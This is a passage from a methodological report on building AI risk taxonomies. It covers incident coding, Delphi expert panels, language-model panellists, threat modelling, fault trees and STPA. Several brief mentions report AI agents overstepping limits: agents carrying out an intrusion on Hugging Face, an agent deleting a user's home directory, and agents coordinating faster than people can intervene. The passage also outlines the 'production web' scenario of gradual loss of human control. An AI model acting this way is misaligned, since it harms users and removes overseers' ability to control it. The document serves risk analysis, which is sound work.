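Whether an incident can have more than one label affects the statistics. Rao and colleagues allowed one domain per incident. If a coder following that rule files the Hugging Face case under cyberattacks, it does not count toward the share of incidents in which AI pursues its own goals, and a reader could still believe that no such incident has been documented. A database that allows several labels would list the case under both headings.

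The events are related to Weidinger and colleagues' entry on writing attack code but don't match it, because the agents carried out the intrusion themselves. They also came five years after the 2021 report set aside distant capabilities. A taxonomy that excludes risks because they seem distant needs a set date for reconsidering them.

Earlier signs had appeared on a smaller scale. One Reddit user in the study by Rowe and colleagues returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. The study has a subcategory for runaway actions by autonomous agents, and the number of posts in it began to rise steeply in early 2026. A builder who watched both sources would have had reason to add an entry for unauthorised actions by agents before the summer's disclosures.

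### How to run the check

A builder with limited time can code a sample of 100 to 200 incidents. The details of the sample matter more than its size.

1. Draw cases from at least two sources that collect them differently, such as a hand-edited database and user complaints. Note the date and the definition each one uses.
2. Let coders choose several categories or none, and add the cases that fit none to the log of uncoded items.
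3. Publish the coders' agreement on incidents as well as on risks from the literature. If a language model does the coding, use the same model for both sources.
4. For each category without a case, write down what would prevent one from reaching the database. Then name a source that could contain the evidence, such as electricity records for environmental harm or labour statistics for lost income.
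5. Repeat the search for every anticipated risk on a fixed schedule, and note which part of the risk each new case confirms.

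## Using expert elicitation to find and weigh categories

Incident databases contain no evidence about a risk that has never caused an incident, so taxonomy builders have to rely on judgement to decide whether to include it and how much attention it deserves. Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting judgements from specialists where direct measurement is impossible. Builders can use it to add categories to a taxonomy and to weigh existing ones. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to weigh categories.

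### How a Delphi study works

The best-known form of elicitation is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed in the 1950s. A full study for a harm taxonomy would have six steps:

1. Choose the panel. The organisers define expertise and recruit from several disciplines.
2. Hold an open round. Each expert lists the risks they can think of before seeing anyone else's list, and the organisers merge duplicates.
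3. Collect estimates. Each expert privately judges how likely and how severe each risk is, and gives reasons.
4. Send feedback. A facilitator circulates the spread of estimates and the main arguments, without names.
5. Invite revision. Experts keep or change their estimates, and the organisers may repeat the feedback.
6. Combine the answers, usually as a mean or median.

Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one. Feedback lets someone who misread a question, or didn't know a relevant fact, correct their answer.

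Organisers can also score the experts on questions to which only the organisers know the answers, as in a method named after the risk analyst Roger Cooke. Suppose an expert gives ranges that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. If the true value falls outside half of them, the expert is overconfident, and the organisers give their other estimates less weight.

Expert elicitation takes time and money. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical three-round study takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A US assessment of accident risks at five nuclear plants, published in 1990, needed several hundred experts and several years.

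### The 2026 study of 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues recruited people from 37 countries who had at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive publications on AI governance and risk. They ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all of them. Experts estimated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

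For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes governments and organisations add no new AI-specific mitigations. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumes they make cost-effective efforts to address the risks. In later rounds, the experts saw the distribution of the panel's answers and its anonymous comments, with AI-written summaries.

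The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual. Mitigations lowered every estimate, but none fell below 5% and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 to 5, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

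| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

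The mean treats every step on the scale as equal. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm (level 3, which includes 1 to 99 deaths) scores 3.0, as does a risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. Steady, well-documented harms can therefore rank above more extreme ones. False information made the top five, while AI pursuing its own goals did not, although that risk had about a 17% chance of catastrophe.

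The panel's weights also differ from those in the literature. Competitive dynamics, meaning races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems, tied for first in the panel's mean severity ratings. It accounts for only 1% of the coded risks in the March 2025 edition of the MIT repository, so a regulator who set priorities by counting entries would have put it near the bottom.

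The experts' judgments are not an independent check on the literature. Of the 272 experts, 231 (85%) had at least three substantive publications on AI governance and risk, so many of them contribute to the body of work the repository catalogues.

### One threshold for deaths, money and rights

A catastrophic outcome in this study means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-wide intangible damage such as global democratic collapse. The scale covers ten areas of harm, and experts gave one combined estimate for each risk.

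These outcomes are not equally bad. US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more. At $10 million, a loss of $100 billion is equivalent to about 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the study's threshold of one million. Saeri and colleagues similarly suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

Several experts noted that financial losses alone could easily meet the definition of catastrophic. One calculated that a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries losing a year of work would qualify, even in a future that went well overall. Another wrote that AI financial scams already exceed $20 billion a year, which would total $100 billion over the five years even if they didn't increase.

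Saeri and colleagues had already raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some risks cause more damage than that every year. But "severe" losses still stop at $10 billion, so the scale now has no level for a $50 billion loss.

Combining these outcomes makes the estimates harder to use. The panel gave both environmental harm and weapons a 12% chance of catastrophe with mitigations, but some experts may have been thinking of financial losses and others of mass deaths. A government preparing for a pandemic made with the help of AI can't tell how much of the 12% for weapons reflects the risk of mass deaths.

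The definition also blurs the difference between documented and anticipated harms, because existing fraud that continues at its present rate can get the same label as an unprecedented disaster. One expert asked whether the panel should count all harm involving AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The two methods could give very different estimates for fraud, since fraudsters stole money before they had AI.

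Readers also can't combine the probabilities of the 18 risks as if the risks were independent, because they overlap. An attack with an AI-designed virus, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel to estimate a joint probability, and they warn against inferring a high one.

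Separate questions about deaths, money and rights would solve part of the problem, but they would add a lot of work. Rating 24 risks in two scenarios already takes 48 distributions, and splitting each one into ten areas would take 480. It would be easier to ask each expert which kind of catastrophe they mainly had in mind.

### Why the list matters more than the votes

The 24 risks were the subdomains of the MIT taxonomy, which came from a literature review. Saeri and colleagues chose it because they considered it the most comprehensive synthesis available and wanted confidence that it represented the full range of risks. A review of published frameworks cannot provide that confidence.

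Saeri and colleagues describe no step at which experts could add a risk. The experts rated the 24 subdomains from the first round onwards, and when asked for their greatest concerns, they chose up to three from the same list. They could therefore change the weight of a listed risk, but could account for a missing one only in a comment or in their estimate for a similar risk.

Even a category on the list might not get a usable weight. None of the ten areas of harm included damage to AI systems, so the researchers told experts to adapt the human rights column when they rated AI welfare. The experts found this difficult, and the researchers left the results out of their main figures. The five-year period also excluded some harms, such as the disastrous decisions about AI welfare that one expert considered reasonably likely in the 2030s.

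The comments contain useful criticism of the categories. One expert argued that lack of transparency does no significant harm in itself, because its effects belong under other risks. Another called multi-agent systems a catalyst for other risks more than a separate one. Peter Slattery, who worked on both the taxonomy and the panel study, made a similar point when he told Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, that competitive dynamics is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". All three are hazards more than harms, and a taxonomy builder could use such comments to separate the two.

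A Delphi study traditionally starts with an open question, which could have revealed missing risks. A large panel makes this more likely. If 2% of specialists would name a certain missing risk without prompting, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one of 272 independent experts names it, but only a 33% chance with 20 experts. Asking everyone one open question is therefore better than leaving the list to a small committee.

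The organisers should ask that question before showing any categories, then show the existing taxonomy and ask again what is missing. They should also keep any risk that only one person names until the panel has rated it, or they will lose rarely mentioned harms, as literature reviews do.

Open rounds have drawbacks. If 272 people each name five risks, somebody has to sort 1,360 answers, which requires the same judgements as coding a literature. Experts then have to rate a longer list, and Saeri and colleagues kept to 24 categories partly to limit that burden.

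Asking experts for suggestions doesn't always produce new categories. It brought multi-agent risks to the MIT team's attention, but Shelby and colleagues reported no new type of harm from their consultation.

### Language models as panellists

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could replace experts in estimating quantities. They created five panellists from one model by giving each a persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. They used three benchmarks that record how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, hid one success rate, showed the panel the others and asked for the missing figure.

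For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, correlations with the true figures ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. Average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points when guessing the mean of the other agents.

These are good results, but the test used a single round, so it doesn't measure what Delphi feedback adds. It also relied on known results for similar agents. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation became negative on two of the three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent outperformed every agent the panel had seen. For a risk that has never materialised, there is no table of similar results to base an estimate on.

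The panellists were also too sure of themselves. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz compared the models' estimates with those of human panels for quantities that nobody can observe. In a study of how much AI helps people write malware, GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one human panel on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. In a study of sea-level rise, both models put the ice sheets' contribution by 2050 under high warming at about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. Agreement with experts is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate, because language models learn from text that experts write. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that none of their tests can conclusively prove such estimates correct.

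The personas added little variety. In a reproduced study of ransomware, different personas on one model differed by 2.4 points per task in the first round, and feedback reduced the difference to 0.5. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after feedback. A builder who wants varied opinions should therefore use several models.

Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to estimate quantities, not to propose risks, so their results are not evidence that a model would notice a missing category. But models can help test a questionnaire. In the ransomware study, the briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was only about the payment, but most panellists multiplied the two figures. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimate was within 6% of the human median. A similar trial run might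 have caught some of the confusion over the $100 billion threshold before 272 people answered the survey.

### Panel selection and anchoring

People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other specialists. Saeri and colleagues recruited partly through a public form, and of the 826 experts they could track from invitations, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Experts also rated the risks in their own fields, and they may consider those risks especially serious.

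The experts' choices of their greatest concerns offer a partial check on this, because every expert saw all 24 risks when choosing. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27% of experts, and power centralisation came second with 24%. Both also ranked near the top for severity, so these results don't depend only on specialists rating their own subjects. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the concerns but 20th for severity. The severity scale may miss part of what worries people about it, or people outside the field may overestimate the danger.

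The panel also lacked some of the people who could add the most to a literature review, such as those with access to unpublished analyses of misuse. Saeri and colleagues list the type of organisation for 227 experts, of whom only nine worked for a leading AI company and 12 for a government. They list a region for 211, of whom three were from Latin America and the Caribbean and two from Africa. A builder can set quotas for such groups and publish each group's estimates separately.

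Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. In a Delphi study, that number may be the panel's average or the expert's own earlier answer, which the 2026 survey filled in automatically in later rounds. Lorenz and Fritz found that disagreement among the human experts in the ransomware study, as measured by the spread of their answers, fell by about a quarter after feedback. The experts may have learned from one another or simply conformed, and the drop in spread is consistent with either.

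It helps when experts give written reasons for their ratings. One expert in the 2026 study raised their rating of schools' vulnerability to multi-agent risks from minimal to high, explaining that students, teachers and administrators all now use AI tools. Another disagreed with the panel and kept a low rating for regulators' responsibility for fraud, comparing regulators to judges, who do not commit the crimes they punish. Publishing the first-round estimates beside the final ones would show how much the feedback changed the group's estimates.

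### Calibration on rare events

A calibrated forecaster's 10% predictions come true about one time in ten. Saeri and colleagues note that their experts are specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, and they describe no scoring of them on questions with known answers. They also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have a strong record on general forecasting questions. The extreme outcomes concern the future, so this difference doesn't show that the experts are wrong.

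In some AI forecasts that have already resolved, people made the opposite error and underestimated progress. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. But the damage a system does depends on who uses it and which safeguards work, as well as on what it can do.

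The 2026 panel's estimates run to 2030, so it is too early to score them. One expert singled out multi-agent risks because agents might coordinate and exploit vulnerabilities faster than people could intervene. Within a year, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The warning was good, but the experts commented on so many dangers that some were likely to come true.

Even in 2030, the evidence on the panel's estimates may be weak. Suppose the panel had given each of the 24 risks a 10% chance and the risks were independent. If the estimates were right, there would still be an 8% chance of no catastrophe. If the true chance were 5% for each risk, the chance of no catastrophe would be 29%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be evidence against the panel's estimates but would not refute them.

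Comparison with other forecasts doesn't settle the matter either. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but by that standard estimates of 20% and 2% could count as consistent.

One reply is to use the estimates to set priorities rather than treat them as probabilities. Slattery told Burnham that the researchers were not saying these outcomes would definitely happen, only that experts consider them "worth paying attention to now". Summaries can easily lose this caution. MIT's web page about the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states in a heading that 18 risks "carry ≥10% probability" of catastrophe, whereas the paper describes the figures as expert belief.

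Rankings avoid the problem only if experts are wrong by a similar amount about every risk. That is doubtful, because experts can base cybercrime estimates on past losses but have no such record for AI pursuing its own goals. Saeri and colleagues report more disagreement about risks that lack such a record. Organisers could add a few questions whose answers will be known within a year, such as how many break-ins by AI agents will be reported, and check whether the experts who do well on them rank the risks differently.

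### People without professional expertise

The panel judged AI users and people affected by AI decisions to be the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. Its entry requirements, such as having three publications on AI governance, excluded most of these people.

Saeri and colleagues needed people who could estimate the probability of mass casualties from 24 technical causes. Benefits claimants have no special ability to do that, but they can tell a taxonomy builder which harms are missing, as Reddit users did through their posts about retired AI companions.

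Affected people can also judge whether a severity scale makes sense. On the scale in the 2026 study, a direct financial loss below $10,000 is "negligible". A family's loss of $9,000 in benefits could get that rating unless the expert thinks to add up the losses of all the families. If affected people help write the list and the scale, and specialists then estimate the likelihoods, each group answers the questions it knows most about.

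## Deriving categories from threat models and hazard analysis

Threat modelling and hazard analysis give analysts a procedure for identifying AI risks, whereas experts who answer an open question tend to name whatever comes to mind. The analyst starts from how a system works, or from what an attacker needs, and reasons step by step to the damage that could follow, whether or not it has happened yet. Li and colleagues contrast this with their own incident study, which they liken to a post-mortem. The study could start only after something had gone wrong, and public reports did not let them examine a system's components.

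### Threat models

A threat model has four parts: an actor or failure that starts a chain of events, a capability the chain depends on, the intermediate steps, and the resulting harm.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal who wants a company's money |
| Capability | Software that imitates a manager's voice |
| Steps | Find a recording of the manager, phone an employee, give an urgent reason to pay, move the money before anyone checks |
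| Harm | The company loses the money, and the employee may lose their job |

To find new categories, the analyst changes one part at a time and asks whether the chain still works. Suppose the company has replaced the employee with an AI agent that approves invoices. The criminal no longer needs a voice, only a document that persuades the agent. Suppose the criminal is then replaced by a supplier's AI sales agent that has learned that exaggerated invoices get paid. Nobody intends a fraud, but the company still loses money. The analyst can now add "deception between AI agents" to the taxonomy without waiting for a case. The analyst can also use these variations to test safeguards. For example, requiring employees to ring the manager back before paying would stop the original fraud, but not the two versions without an employee.

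*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, warns against treating a capability as a risk. A test showing that a model imitates voices well fills in only one row of the table.

Threat modelling is most developed in computer security, where analysts can draw on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that intruders use. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for chemical or biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control, so analysts in those areas have to invent more of the steps themselves.

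### Critch and Russell's decision tree

A threat model describes one route to harm. Critch and Russell (2023) designed the taxonomy in *TASRA* to cover every route by which AI could harm a whole society. They borrowed the idea from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure and divide its possible causes until the branches cover all circumstances. Their tree starts from the condition that AI technology has caused harm on a societal scale, and divides the cases by who created the technology and what the creators expected.

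| Question about the technology | Answer | Resulting type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is mainly accountable for creating it? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many firms interact and crash a market |
| If so, did the creators expect a major impact on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected | People find an unexpected use for a research prototype |
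| If so, did they expect a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected | A popular product creates problems that it only partly solves, and only for its users |
| If so, did they intend harm? | No | 4. Wilful indifference | A company accepts pollution or misinformation as a side effect of profit |
| If so, did they act for a state? | No | 5. Criminal weaponisation | Terrorists build a harmful system |
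| | Yes | 6. State weaponisation | A government uses AI in a war |

The tree is logically exhaustive. Each question has only two answers, so every case of societal harm falls under exactly one type, including cases that nobody has thought of. This follows from the form of the questions and requires no knowledge of AI. Critch and Russell give the example of a taxonomy that sorts harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which is also exhaustive but useless. They consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

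An exhaustive tree can therefore still hide cases that nobody has imagined. Suppose millions of people grieved after a company retired their AI companion. The case would probably belong under "worse than expected", but someone could have drawn the whole tree without thinking of it. A user who tries to classify a missing harm in a taxonomy made from a literature review will often notice the gap, because no category fits. An exhaustive tree already has a category for the harm, so it looks complete even though nobody has written a test for that harm.

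The questions also leave room for judgement. In one company, the engineers may expect a risk that the executives dismiss. A criminal who misuses an ordinary chatbot did not create it, so a literal reader would classify the case by what its developer expected, not what the criminal wanted. Critch and Russell call their first type a hedge in case the other five are not exhaustive, because those five depend on the creators sharing an intention.

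The first type is also where the tree is most useful for finding risks. Critch and Russell observe that most research on societal-scale risk had concentrated on a single AI system with the wrong goals. Asking what happens when no one group is accountable led them to a different story, the "production web":

1. Companies adopt AI assistants that recommend profitable decisions, and the assistants gradually take over the managers' jobs.
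2. Fully automated companies work faster than their competitors and prefer to trade with one another, so the remaining companies automate or close.
3. Automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing become able to supply one another without anyone else.
4. Auditors can no longer follow the records, and people can't agree on when to intervene.
5. The firms use up farmland, water and other resources that people need, and people can no longer stop them easily.

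This is a gradual loss of control that needs no attacker and no single AI system that escapes its operator. It has a partial precedent in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of US shares within minutes. People reversed most of that damage, whereas in the story they act too late. The crash supports the claim that automated systems can together do damage that no one planned, but it gives little support to the later steps, which rest on argument.

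### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Critch and Russell's tree sorts harms but does not show which decisions inside an organisation could cause them. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines those decisions. Engineers had used fault trees and similar methods since the mid-twentieth century to trace accidents to broken parts and human errors. In the early 2000s the safety researcher Nancy Leveson proposed treating safety as a property of the whole system, because software, people and organisations can interact dangerously even if each works as intended. She and John Thomas then developed STPA from that idea.

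Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted the method to AI. It has four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The analyst lists what the people involved could lose. A loss can be anything they value, so privacy counts as well as life and property. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to those losses and draws a boundary around what the organisation can control. In the authors' example, a firm repairing a roof can put fences along its edges but cannot fence the neighbour's roof.
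2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of the controllers, which may be people, organisations or algorithms, and of what each one controls. It shows the actions that each controller can take and the feedback that comes back. It also records each controller's process model, meaning its picture of the current situation.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each action, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to take it, to omit it or to mistime it.
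4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst works out why a controller might act unsafely. The feedback may be missing, for example, or the controller's picture of the situation may be wrong. The explanations become safety requirements.

Rismani and colleagues tried the method on a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the steps carried over to AI but needed adjustment, partly because nobody can fully inspect how a large generative model reaches its output.

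STPA requires much more access than a literature review. For the insulin program, the lead author met two of the researchers monthly for eight months. The work on image generators took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Outsiders analysing a commercial product might get no such access.

### Worked example: one fraud model, many payment firms

Suppose many payment firms rely on one supplier's AI model to check payments for fraud. The supplier issues a faulty update, and the model blocks legitimate payments at every firm at once. An analyst can identify this hazard before it occurs.

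**Losses and hazards.** Three losses matter here. People cannot buy what they need and shops cannot sell, payment firms lose income, and criminals steal money. Two hazards could lead to them:

- Hazard A: many firms reject legitimate payments at the same time.
- Hazard B: payments go through without a working fraud check.

The hazards an analysis identifies depend on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. A payment firm would normally analyse only its own operations and would write "our firm rejects legitimate payments", which is a nuisance because customers can use another card. An analyst has to include the supplier and the other firms to see that the other card may fail too.

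In the control structure, the supplier controls the model by releasing and withdrawing updates, and the model controls payments by approving or blocking them. Each firm's staff can override the model or switch to a backup, and a financial regulator can impose requirements on the firms. The feedback consists of fraud reports, complaints and the share of payments blocked.

**Unsafe control actions.** The diagram yields at least these:

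| Controller | Action or omission | Context that makes it unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Releases an update to all firms together | The tests missed a common kind of legitimate payment | A |
| Supplier | Withdraws the update too late | Firms are already rejecting legitimate payments | A |
| Model | Blocks a payment | The payment is legitimate, and the customer's other cards depend on the same model | A |
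| Firm's staff | Do not switch to a backup | The model is blocking far more payments than usual | A |
| Firm's staff | Switch off the fraud checks | They have no other way of catching fraud | B |

**Loss scenarios.** A faulty update causes the outage, but staff may prolong it by leaving the model on for sensible reasons. A blocked payment never leads to a fraud report, so an overcautious model appears to prevent more fraud than usual. Each firm sees only its own figures, and its staff may conclude that criminals have launched a wave of attacks. When firms eventually switch to their backup supplier, some discover that it uses the same model.

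The requirements follow from these explanations. The supplier should release each update to a few firms first and keep the old version ready. Firms should share their blocking rates and check what their backups run on.

The resulting category is the simultaneous failure of organisations that depend on the same AI system. It also covers cases like an applicant whom every employer rejects because they all use the same screening tool. A taxonomy could list shared dependence as the hazard and lost access to payments or jobs as the harm, and mark the payment outage as anticipated.

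A review that included only documented harms would not have produced the entry before such an outage. Even after one, a coder would probably have classified the reports under unreliable systems, because the model had made mistakes. Shelby and colleagues' review came close, but it mentioned flash crashes only within a broader harm.

Documentation from outside AI would not have helped either. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The outage is one of the best-documented accidents of its kind, but a reviewer of AI harms would normally exclude it because an AI model did not cause it.

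A review that accepted arguments as well as cases would have been more likely to find this hazard, since researchers have written about the dangers of many organisations adopting the same algorithm. In this example, STPA gives the hazard its own entry, with a list of conditions that an auditor can check, though the method does not guarantee new ideas.

How Critch and Russell's tree classifies the outage depends on how the analyst describes it. The supplier expected its model to matter but not to be dangerous, so the outage fits "worse than expected". But no single group decided that the whole payment system should depend on one model, and an analyst who sees that dependence as the problem would choose "diffusion of responsibility".

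### Probabilistic risk assessment

STPA identifies hazards but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Probabilistic risk assessment does. It is modeled on the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study used diagrams called fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, and works forwards through the success or failure of each safeguard.

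In a fault tree for the payment example, mass blocking might require a faulty update, tests that miss the fault, and a simultaneous release to all firms. Suppose the supplier releases 12 updates a year to everyone at once, 5% of them have a serious fault, and tests miss 20% of those faults. The expected number of outages is 12 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.12 a year, or about one every eight years. If the supplier tried each update on a few firms first and caught three-quarters of the faults that the tests missed, the figure would fall to 0.03, or about one every 33 years.

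Multiplying the failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent or the analyst has accounted for their dependence. Suppose each of ten firms has a 1% chance of a blocking failure in a given week. If they use ten unrelated models, the chance that all ten fail in the same week is 0.01¹⁰, which is negligible. If they share one model and it causes all the failures, the chance is 1%.

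Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, although this is seldom justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware escape detection. Accounting for such dependencies takes a lot of work because the number of parameter pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten.

Analysts of nuclear plants can list most of the ways a pump or valve fails. Doing the same for a language model is much harder, because people use it for thousands of purposes and its errors may look like correct answers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) therefore changes the method. Assessors place each risk in a band and record their assumptions instead of deriving single probabilities from past failures.

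To find hazards, assessors examine the system's capabilities, subject knowledge and affordances (actions available to it, such as sending money), and the areas of life it could affect. For each one, they consider both competence and incompetence. An incompetent fraud-detection model blocks legitimate payments, while a very competent one may lead firms to dismiss their fraud investigators, leaving nobody to take over when it fails. Few reviewers would code that as a harm from the model, since it had been working well.

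Assessors also trace each pathway both from the system to the harm and from the harm back to the system. But they still begin with a prewritten list of aspects, so they could miss a hazard that involves nothing on it.

### Generated scenarios for workplace agents

In August 2026, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning on a large scale in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* to build a taxonomy of risks from AI agents at work. They suspected that incident databases would miss risks that develop slowly. They first described where risks could arise: in the agents, their goals and their environment; in how people interact with the agents; and in the wider effects on organisations and society.

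They put this framework into a prompt for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, along with 2,078 descriptions of computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. The model wrote up to five scenarios per task, 8,356 in all. The researchers added 11 failure cases from a study in which people deliberately tested groups of agents, and 222 workplace incidents from three public databases.

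They then tried to fit all 8,589 into the taxonomy that Li and colleagues had built from incidents. GPT-4o-mini matched the generated scenarios, and researchers matched the documented cases by hand. The team looked for recurring themes among the scenarios that did not fit and added categories or subcategories. The final taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

The main text does not mark which categories were new. Comparing their names with the 12 categories of Li and colleagues gives a good indication:

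| Category | Generated scenarios | Closest category by name in Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | 2,558 | None |
| Capability erosion | 1,782 | None |
| Operational failures | 744 | None |
| Defective outputs | 666 | Misinformation, in part |
| Reputational risks | 518 | Reputational |
| Financial losses | 485 | Financial and business |
| Physical risks | 467 | Physical |
| Discriminatory outcomes | 350 | Representation and toxicity |
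| Psychological and social risks | 339 | Psychological |
| Strategic failures | 293 | None |
| Employment displacement | 82 | None |
| Societal functioning risks | 34 | Societal and cultural |
| Environmental and ecosystem risks | 30 | Environmental |
| Manipulative behaviour | 8 | None |
| Geopolitical and security risks | 0 | Political and economic, in part |

Six categories have no counterpart by name, though some may have appeared as a single harm within a broader category. Job loss, for example, could belong under political and economic harm.

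A comparison with ten earlier classifications gives firmer evidence for two of the six. La Malfa and colleagues found that none of the ten fully matched operational failures, such as an agent that halts production, or strategic failures. Eight omitted operational failures entirely, and seven omitted strategic failures. The payment outage would be an operational failure for each firm, so these gaps support the suspicion that reviews tend to neglect this kind of harm.

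It is harder to say which categories had no incident behind them, because the main text does not divide the 233 documented cases among the categories. Capability erosion probably has few, since workers lose skills, or stop checking an agent's output, only gradually. But that is not enough reason for a builder who copies the taxonomy to mark capability erosion, or any other category, as undocumented. A column with the number of documented cases in each category would have answered the question.

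Without documented incidents, the taxonomy would have lacked one of its 15 categories, geopolitical and security risks, because the language model produced no scenarios that belonged there. The prompts concerned individual tasks, such as diagnosing a patient or reviewing a company's objectives, which are poor starting points for thinking about relations between states.

Capability erosion was also already a known risk. La Malfa and colleagues point to a 1983 paper warning that people lose practice when automation is reliable, and a literature reviewer who searched human factors research could have found it. The scenarios made the risk prominent. Of those on capability erosion, 97% involved an agent that assisted a worker instead of replacing one, and most concerned the loss of judgement and oversight.

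La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that the counts in the table reflect the tasks, the prompt and the model, not how often the risks occur. As a quality check, 45 workers in ten occupations each rated the plausibility of ten scenarios about their own occupation, giving an average of 4.03 out of 5. Their 450 ratings covered only 100 different scenarios, about 1% of the total. Workers can judge whether a scenario sounds realistic, but not necessarily how often it will happen.

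### How much hazard analyses miss

No analyst can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Jackson and colleagues say that even in cybersecurity, with its established catalogues, scenarios cover only part of the possible risks, and that nobody has an objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. They conclude that many current risk estimates may be lower bounds. A regulator can't use a lower bound to declare a system safe, though it can help a company compare two safeguards.

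Literature reviews have the same weakness, since saturation does not prove completeness either. But outsiders can see where to look for omissions in a hazard analysis. For example, a reader of the payment analysis can ask about an excluded controller, such as the company that hosts the supplier's servers. Readers can also check a literature review's search terms, but they learn little from them about how the harm might happen.

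Jackson and colleagues also point out that nobody can test models of AI catastrophes against outcomes the way insurers test flood models against flood records. Older safety fields do have outcomes to test against, and two nuclear accidents show what careful analysts can miss.

In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The Reactor Safety Study, though it examined other plants, had already identified small leaks as an important route to a meltdown. But analysts at the time mostly modelled operators who failed to act. The operators at Three Mile Island, misled by their instruments, instead cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

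In 2011 a tsunami cut the power to several reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three melted down. Risk analysts had usually studied one reactor at a time, so their models left out causes that could disable several at once. A payment firm that analyses only its own operations similarly leaves out causes that could disable several firms at once.

In both cases analysts had already identified the broad category, loss of reactor cooling, but missed an important route to it. If that pattern holds for AI, hazard analysis will be better for supplying a taxonomy's categories than for estimating how much weight each deserves. But two accidents are too few to establish a pattern, and they don't show how often analysts miss a hazard. Measuring that would require comparing a large set of old analyses with every later accident, including the minor ones.

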